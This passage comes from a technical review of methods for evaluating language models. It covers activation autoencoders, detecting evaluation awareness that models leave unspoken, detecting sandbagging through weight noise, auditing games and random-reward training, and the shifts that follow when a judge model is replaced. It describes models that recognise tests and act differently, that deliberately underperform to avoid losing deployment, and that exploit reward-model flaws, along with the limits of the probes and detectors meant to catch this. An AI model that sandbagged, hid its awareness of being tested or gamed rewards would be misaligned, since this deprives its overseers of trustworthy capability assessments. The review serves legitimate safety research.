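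Even the free-text methods benefited somewhat from the list, because the software searched each answer for one of the 20 words. Without a list, a researcher would have to decide when two differently worded answers agree, and the confidence estimates might be worse.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits what it can learn to report. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it, z. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an activation, ĥ(z). The verbalizer's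 reward depends on how close the result is to the original:

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

All activations are scaled to a length of 1. The reward is therefore 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for one at right angles to the original. During training, the verbalizer learns to write text that earns higher rewards while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

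FVE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

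A further experiment tested whether the explanations describe something the target model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 received a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for an odd one. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is fairly good evidence that the explanation had captured the model's reason for choosing even numbers, because the edit didn't simply insert the desired answer.

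### Suspicion of being tested that models don't voice

A safety test may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model recognises the test and acts differently. Developers usually count how often models say in their reasoning that they are being tested, but this count can fall while recognition rises. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Claude Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%). But it was less likely to mention being tested without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%).

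Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for unvoiced suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. A language model graded the explanations, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test.

More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% on real claude.ai conversations. It was 4% (two of 50) on internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both of the transcripts counted as aware were about designing evaluations.

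The researchers treated the Claude Code rate as an approximate noise floor. But that rate comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%, and a rate just above 5% on a coding test might not reflect a real difference. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is more convincing evidence of one.

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language-model grader on 97% of them. But even a 3% false-positive rate could lead to a flag on 78% of ordinary transcripts, because false alarms add up over 50 explanations. The low flag rates on real use are much better evidence that false alarms are rare on ordinary text.

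Since nobody can observe directly what a model suspects, the researchers checked whether the measurement changed in the expected direction:

- The measured rate was generally higher on tests than in real use.
- They added a direction to the model's activations that separated prompts stating that the model was being tested from similar prompts that did not. This raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
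- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences could be chance.

The second check is partly circular. The verbalizer reads the same activations that the researchers altered, so it might report the added direction whether or not that direction affected how strongly the model represented its situation as a test. The other two checks would succeed even if the autoencoder only detected exam-like text. Some of the explanations that counted as aware only named a format, such as a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark), and a model can recognise an exam question without representing its situation as a test.

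In the blackmail evaluation, which allows a rare direct comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. Random sampling explains part of this, because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even the explanations for tokens right beside the remark did not mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing conditions but is not calibrated, and they call the threshold of one explanation in 50 arbitrary. If 1% of the explanations for a transcript refer to a test, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including one, while a sample of 10 has about a 10% chance. A rate of 26% therefore does not mean that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems.

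### Why better reconstruction can bring more confabulation

The explanations also contain confabulations, fluent statements that a model's input does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) evaluated four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge answering questions about the original text from the explanation alone classified properties such as topic and tense correctly 79.4–85.7% of the time. A separate check of each assertion in the explanations against the text found that 76.3–92.6% were unsupported or contradicted.

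Both results are possible because a false detail can still convey something true about the text. One source text gave a singer's stage name and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was revealing a real name, but it gave several invented names instead. It would help someone classify the text but mislead someone looking for the name.

The reward allows this because text that mentions an invented name may bring the reconstructor closer to the original activation than text that mentions no name, and the verbalizer gets no penalty for the falsehood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results fit this account. Removing a true claim from an explanation harmed reconstruction most, but removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim.

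Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and tracked an index that combined unsupported assertions with writing defects. The index's correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 to 0.96. Both would correlate if they rose during training, even if neither caused the other, so this alone doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders.

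The share of unsupported assertions rose by at most about 11 percentage points in the retrained models, to around 80%, so most of the problem existed before reconstruction training. The first stage of training may be responsible, because it teaches the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by a model that had read the whole text. A single activation may not contain all the details in such a summary, in which case the verbalizer would have to guess them.

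Lek and colleagues also found that the reward ignores some true information. For a given explanation z, let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that it could describe. The lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four is zero, so the best possible error is 2. An explanation that narrows it down to "east or west" is informative, but the average of those two directions is also zero, so the error remains 2 and the verbalizer's reward does not increase.

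Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation:

noisy copy = a × h + b × random noise

The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the reward combines its accuracy over many noise levels. If a noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" rules out north and helps the reconstructor recover east. The verbalizer can now earn a reward for a true statement that only narrows the possibilities.

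| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted assertions | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
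| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA preserved classification accuracy and reduced confabulation, but most assertions were still unsupported.

One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made all the judgements in this evaluation, with no human labels to check them against, so the comparison between the two training methods is more reliable than the absolute percentages.

The evaluation also compares explanations with the text, which may differ from what the activation contains. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and explanations of its activations mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it. Those mentions led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Lek and colleagues' judge could have counted a claim that the user was Russian as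 unsupported, even though the activations apparently represented a Russian user.

They excluded claims about hidden computation from their count, so the 76–93% figure does not apply to statements that a model suspects a test. But related confabulations could still affect measurements of how often models suspect one. If a verbalizer tends to invent details that suit the text, it will invent a benchmark's name more often for an exam question than for an ordinary chat, and the low rate on real use would not reveal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting claims that recur across tokens, but under their rule a single explanation is enough to count a transcript as aware.

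### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using model organisms, as Bloom's developers did. Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots. An AI agent investigating the model identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

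The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models, though they did mention some of the odd habits the motive produced. An explanation may therefore omit a hidden motive because the researcher chose the wrong layer.

Test awareness changes from prompt to prompt, so it needs a different kind of known answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, November 2026). They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way, then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

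How often the model wrote § usually depended on what the system prompt said about testing. On HarmBench, the model wrote § in 5.0% of its answers normally and in 94.3% when told that it was being evaluated. When told that it was not being evaluated, it wrote § in less than 1% of answers on every dataset tested, including MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where the normal rate was 99.7%.

The researchers used § as the label and tested three kinds of instrument, all built on the original Qwen model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. Besides probes and an activation oracle, they tested the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later on. These are the AUROCs of the best version of each, using activations from just before the model began to reason:

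| Instrument | WildChat (real chats) | BBH (reasoning questions) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.632 |

No instrument was reliable across all four datasets, and on Triggers (a set of prompts for studying test awareness) none was clearly better than chance. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of 10 probes, the best of 22 lens readings and the best of 18 oracle readings using the same data that produced the figures. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best of the 18 readings still had a median of 0.580, so the training added little.

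The labels also revealed a misleading result. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so an instrument could do well on BBH just by detecting the word.

The main advantage of labelling each prompt is that researchers can check whether an instrument detects when the model treats a prompt as a test, or only recognises exam-like text. An instrument that only recognised exam-like text could still separate benchmarks from real chats and register a drop when someone made the prompts more realistic. But its AUROC would be about 0.5 on a set of equally exam-like prompts, only some of which the model treats as tests. These labels also let researchers count missed cases, which group averages cannot show.

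Writing § is still a behaviour, so the model may sometimes recognise a test without doing it. The model may also recognise the test only after it has begun to reason, in which case an earlier reading could not have detected that recognition. However, the probes did not do consistently better at later points.

§ mostly follows the cues of quiz-like questions. It had a correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions, but −0.09 with its remarks about someone testing the model's intentions. On scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail evaluation, the model wrote the symbol in only 0.4% of its answers, even when told it was being evaluated. The symbol therefore can't show how well an instrument would detect suspicion in the staged dilemmas that many safety tests use.

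## Noise and random rewards as tests for hidden ability

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill, or a model might hold back because it has read that a high score would have consequences. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few. A low score does not show whether a model can't do a task or is holding back. Researchers have therefore tried altering models in ways that should raise the score only if the model has hidden ability.

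### Adding noise to the weights

Random noise in a model's weights usually lowers its score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise could raise the score of a model that was sandbagging, probably because it sometimes disrupted whatever was causing the underperformance before it did much damage to the ability. They had predicted this effect, and after confirming it they proposed noise injection as a way to detect sandbagging.

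In the basic procedure, software adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and gave the model the same test at each step. They ran this sweep five times and calculated

improvement ratio = (best score of any noisy version) / (score without noise)

They tested eight models, from Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini to Mistral Large, on multiple-choice questions and school maths problems. In the table, "honest" means the same model without whatever made it underperform. The first two rows show the largest and smallest effects among models told to do badly.

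| Cause of the underperformance | Model and test | Ratio, honest | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to do badly | Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Instructions to do badly | Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Training to do badly without a password | DeepSeek Math 7B, maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Training to do badly without a password | Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
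| A reason to do badly | Mistral Large, maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic. The prompt asked the model for its best work, but the model also read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it got more than 5% of arithmetic questions right. It solved about 20 of 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note in its reasoning. However, removing a phrase about monitoring from the prompt was enough to end the sandbagging.

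The ratio of 10.29 is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it seems, because noise that merely scrambled the answers would also have raised the score. For a ratio that high, the original score must have been below 10%, and guessing among four options would give about 25%. A score that far below chance is suspicious even without the noise test. The maths results are better evidence, since guessing rarely produces the right number.

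The ratio also depends on the starting score. Suppose weak noise changes eight borderline answers on a 100-question test, each as likely to become right as wrong. The best of 50 noisy versions will typically gain about six right answers by luck. An honest model that started with 60 right answers would have a ratio of 1.10, and one that started with 30 would have 1.20, which is higher than Llama's ratio when it was sandbagging. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model doing its best, so a low starting score and sandbagging always went together. Their data can't show what noise does to an honest model that is bad at the test.

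They argue that the rises are distinctive enough to use without an honest model for comparison. A simple classifier given only the ratio was correct about 96% of the time on models left out of its training. But its threshold had been learned from other honest models.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, run by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones. A second team had to tell them apart without knowing how many of each there were. Each sandbagging model scored at least 10 points higher on at least one test when given a secret password, which showed that it was holding back.

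In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In the second they had another 80 and could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging they gave:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
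| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded values of at least 90% for sandbagging models and at most 50% for honest ones.

The deception probes did better than the investigators realised. They correctly gave Cedar consistently high scores, but the investigators did not trust them enough to act on this. The probes also gave false alarms on other models. The false alarm on Maple came from a poor baseline, a small set of simple chats, and it disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

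Taylor and colleagues applied noise injection to Cedar and Oak after the game, when they already knew that both were sandbagging. Nobody had tried it during the game. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were holding back and 1.038 where they were not. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap heavily. If we treat the reported spreads (0.116 and 0.076) as standard deviations of roughly normal distributions, the AUROC is about 0.66.

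Noise also recovered little of the missing performance. In the five cases where the password helped most, noise multiplied the score by between 1.2 and 1.9. Tice and colleagues had warned that the effect might be weaker on harder tests, where noise may more easily damage the ability itself.

The more basic problem is that noise also tended to raise scores when the model had the password and was no longer sandbagging. Across both conditions, the improvement ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far the model had fallen below the original model it was made from. Noise therefore seems to detect that a model is doing worse than it could, whatever the reason. The analysis did not cover the three honest models in the game, so it gives no false-positive rate for them.

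### A single correct demonstration

Training was much more effective. In the second phase, the investigators took one transcript in which Claude Opus solved a test question and fine-tuned a model on it repeatedly, which is how they caught Cedar sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, the only test where it was sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues did so later. Wherever a model was sandbagging, training on one demonstration from that test raised its score to at least the level it reached with the password.

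Honest models sometimes improved too. A demonstration can teach any model the expected answer format, the right way to call a tool or a better method. Excluding the tic-tac-toe test, the published scores include 18 results for honest models, counting two ordinary Llama models used for comparison. Their gains ranged from 0 to 10 points, with a median of 5. In the four cases of clear sandbagging, the gains were 17, 17, 28 and 36 points. A threshold of 13 points would have separated the two groups.

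That threshold would have been badly wrong on tic-tac-toe, where Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%, although both were honest. The opponent in this test always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points from the demonstration but only 13 from the password, so the demonstration evidently did more than undo the sandbagging.

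### Training on coin flips

A demonstration contains a correct answer, so it may teach the model something new. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a test that avoids this problem. They train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, but assign the rewards by coin toss. Earlier researchers had found that, surprisingly, such training can improve a model.

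At each step, the model writes four answers to a question, and each one receives a random reward r of 1 or 0. The software then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − average reward of the four) / (standard deviation of the four rewards)

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

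A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining two training runs with the same coin flips and random choices but different answer keys. Training never uses the key, so both runs produce exactly the same model. The model therefore can't have learned the task from the answer key, whereas a probe may learn a task from its own labels.

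Scores can still rise because the pushes cancel out only on average. In any single run, the particular sequence of coin flips makes the model drift, and which way it can drift depends on the answers it already tends to write. A lucky run may strengthen a sound method until the model uses it regularly, but only if the model already uses that method sometimes.

Mao and colleagues tested this on saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from different points in its training. Each run had 500 steps on simple arithmetic word problems. Mid-training is a later training stage that uses more carefully selected data, including maths problems.

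| Point in OLMo-2's training | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. With correct rewards, all 12 versions reached 90% in at least one run. An evaluator who relied on random rewards would therefore miss much of what these models could easily learn to do.

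Two conditions seem to matter, and the first is the state of the model. Mao and colleagues trained the second and third versions in the table on the same answers with the same coin flips. The later version gained more on average, 13.7 points versus 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 versus 0.6 with the other.

The other condition is that the prompt must indicate the task. The researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The last mid-training version's score changed by more than 10 points in 16 of 32 runs, but only four of those changes were gains. The best run went from about 20% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run's score changed by more than 10 points. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, so the instruction may not explain the whole contrast.

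Some of the ability that random rewards appear to uncover may already have been visible in the model's answers but missed by the scoring software. At the end of pre-training, the model often answered correctly and then invented another question, and the software could pick up a number from that second question. Ignoring everything from the invented question onward raised the starting score from 2.5% to 41.5%. Scoring also affected the results after training. Fifteen mid-training runs ended at or above 50%, but all of them fell below 50% when the answer had to be in the requested format.

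Mao and colleagues tested only ordinary models that were not sandbagging, so their results don't measure how many sandbagging models the method would catch. The results do show how far an honest model's score can move. An evaluator who treated a large rise as evidence of sandbagging would have raised false alarms on half the runs at the start of mid-training.

### How much honest models improve

Before using any of these methods as a detector, researchers need to measure the distribution of score changes by applying the same procedure to many models they know to be honest. They could then choose a threshold with a known false-positive rate. If 59 independent honest cases all stayed below a threshold, the researchers could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was under 5%. The 18 honest results from the auditing game support only a limit of about 15%, and even that is optimistic because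 several of them come from the same model.

The honest cases have to resemble the real one. They need to come from the same test, as the tic-tac-toe results show, and have similar starting scores, because the improvement ratio depends on the starting score. The number of attempts must also match, since noise injection reports the best of about 500 noisy versions. In the experiment that kept only the maths instruction, an honest model gained more than 10 points in 4 of 32 runs, or 12.5%. At that rate, an evaluator who kept the best of eight runs would see a gain of that size about 66% of the time.

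Results from one honest model may also be a poor guide to another. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B made six false confessions and Llama 3.3 70B made three, while three honest models from other families made none. In the auditing game, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model the investigators knew to be honest, while Cedar and Oak were both made from Llama 3.3 70B.

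The best comparison is probably an honest earlier version of the same model. Taylor and colleagues found that better prompts raised the scores of both honest and sandbagging models, but the sandbagging models generally gained more than the originals they were made from. Outside evaluators rarely have such a version, and if sandbagging arose during main training, there may be no earlier version that is both honest and similarly capable.

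An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on correct demonstrations from the test itself, which removes underperformance whatever its cause. Demonstrations from other tests are not enough, since they did not improve Oak's performance on the hacking challenges. The method may also work less well on models that sandbag for their own reasons than on models that respond to a password.

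Noise injection requires access to the weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with such access can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning on examples. Noise is therefore most useful when evaluators can recognise a right answer but have no worked solution to train on.

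## What happens when the judge model is replaced

Bloom's developers validated Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge by comparing its scores with human ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that model on 5 August 2026, so researchers who use Anthropic's own API now need a different judge. If the new judge gives lower scores for deception, the target models may have become more honest, or the judge may be more lenient.

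### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with this formula:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of an item on one criterion, and each w is the importance the judge gives that criterion. The offset b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total to a score without changing the order of the items. Replacing the judge with a new model can change the offset, the importance of each criterion and the scale separately.

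The table applies this to five imaginary transcripts scored for deception. The old judge weights false statements and concealment equally, so transcript A scores (8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

| Transcript | False statements | Concealment | Old judge | New judge: origin moved | New judge: order changed | New judge: scores collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
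| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | | | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

If only the offset changes, every score shifts by the same amount. Here each score drops by one point, so a researcher with a threshold of 7 flags only A instead of both A and B. The researcher can recalibrate by lowering the threshold to 6 or adding a point to each new score, either of which restores the old flags.

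If the new judge weights the criteria differently, the order of the transcripts can change. Here the new judge ignores concealment, so B overtakes A and D overtakes C. The average is still 5.6, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss the change. The old scores can't be converted to new ones either, because two transcripts with the same old score can get different new scores. Suppose another transcript has 5 for false statements and 9 for concealment. The old judge gives it 7, the same as B, but the new judge gives it 5 and gives B 9. To compare old transcripts with new ones, the researcher has to rescore the old ones with the new judge.

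If the scale becomes too flat, the judge gives very different transcripts the same score. For example, four such transcripts might all get a 7. Recalibration cannot recover the differences between them, so the researcher has to withdraw the judge.

The formula is an idealisation. Nobody can observe how much importance a language model gives each criterion, so Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from patterns in the scores.

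### Three replacements of open models

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The proposals came from a collection based on machine-learning conference submissions. Each pair of versions scored a pool of 220 or 300 proposals and an anchor set, a fixed set of items that researchers rescore after each version change. The 48 anchors included 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones. The table reports each change in standard deviations (SD) of the judges' scores.

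| Replacement | Average score on the pool | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 SD | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 SD | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 SD | 59% | 86% |

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 SD on both the anchors and the pool, a counterexample to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better, so it could be a good replacement after recalibration. Much of the change in the top 30% of the pool was run-to-run variation. Scoring the pool twice with the same version changed 24–29% of that group, and switching to the new version added about 12 percentage points.

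Gemma 4 was not clearly stricter or more lenient overall than the Gemma model it replaced. It was 0.30 SD stricter on the anchors, but the 0.11 SD difference on the pool could be due to chance. The small average on the pool combines larger changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. Some proposals' scores also moved much further than others', and the best straight-line conversion of the old scores, which would correct for Gemma 4 simply spreading its scores more widely, removed less than 8% of this variation. Zhang and Yang therefore classify the replacement as a change of order.

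The conversion did equally badly on Qwen, but that result is less informative. The reliability of each proposal's measured shift was 0.81 for Gemma and only 0.25 for Qwen, so most of the variation in Qwen's shifts was noise that no conversion could remove.

Gemma 4 also agreed most closely with human reviewers among the six judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29–0.35 for the others. Even if a new judge is better, its scores may not be comparable with the old judge's.

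Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. With so many ties, its top 30% is close to arbitrary, since picking proposals at random would change 70% of that group. (Another analysis in the paper implies that 34% of the group changed for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, perhaps because it broke ties differently.)

The model still responded to what it read. It wrote a specific justification for each proposal, with little shared wording. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones (8.75 on average, compared with 8.0), which Mistral-Small 3.1 had failed to do. The model failed at turning its assessment into a number, so a researcher who spot-checked the justifications would have found nothing wrong.

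Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. On a code-review task, the same model's scores did not collapse, and the most common score made up 31% of the total. Researchers should therefore test each combination of model, prompt and task, and withdraw the judge only where it fails.

### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had another model, Phi-4, list neutral facts about each proposal, then added the list to the prompts of the Qwen and Gemma judges. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, and they could rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. Adding only general facts about the research area shrank the gap at least as much, so the small effect seems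 to come from the added text and not from its content.

This was a weak test of whether knowledge explains the gap. In the published example, the facts mostly restate the proposal, which both judges already had. The facts covered only about 5% of the problems that human reviewers had identified. Lists of defects covered 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen but not for Mistral. Facts written by experts might have a larger effect.

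### Five upgrades on student essays

Essay grading uses judge models in the same way as safety measurement. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national exam from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the scores.

The table compares two measures of agreement with human scores. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) is a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

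| Replacement | Change in average score | QWK | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five changes in the average were larger than chance could explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family. Claude Sonnet, for example, became more lenient and then much stricter.

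Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human scores (QWK) stays the same. The prediction failed, because QWK changed in four of the five cases and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Rescoring the same essays with the new version and calculating QWK would usually have revealed the change.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5 as the judge, the average score fell by 133 points while the correlation rose slightly, so someone who calculated only the correlation would probably have missed the drop. Unlike QWK, which compares the scores themselves, correlation ignores a uniform shift, so recalculating the correlation reported for Bloom's judge would not reveal one either.

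Switching to another developer's model can move scores even further. The strictest of the 12 judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 219 points below the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B. Sunkavalli used all the models through Amazon Bedrock, so some of these differences could come from how Amazon runs them.

### What recalibration restores

If a school graded one year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, students who wrote equally well would appear to lose 133 points. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version using 100 human-scored essays, the false decline disappeared on average, but a single school's result could still be off by about 13 points.

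Decisions about individual essays improved less. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's, and the reverse was true of 1%. After adjustment, these figures were 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

Zhang and Yang found a similar limit when they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a judge of proposals. The two versions disagreed in 33% of cases on whether a proposal deserved a score of at least 6, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

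Recalibration can even make things worse if the anchors cover too narrow a range. Gemma 3 had given all its anchors scores between 6 and 8, which left little information about how to convert lower scores. A conversion fitted to 24 of those anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 SD.

For a corrected rate of misbehaviour, the equivalent step is to recalculate the judge's error rates, which avoids the outdated correction described earlier.

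### Newer judges and newer targets

A new judge may not improve accuracy enough to justify all this work. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human-labelled answers. Only two of 18 comparisons between adjacent sizes or releases showed a reliable gain, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before, and the differences in accuracy on pairwise comparisons were at most 2.2 percentage points.

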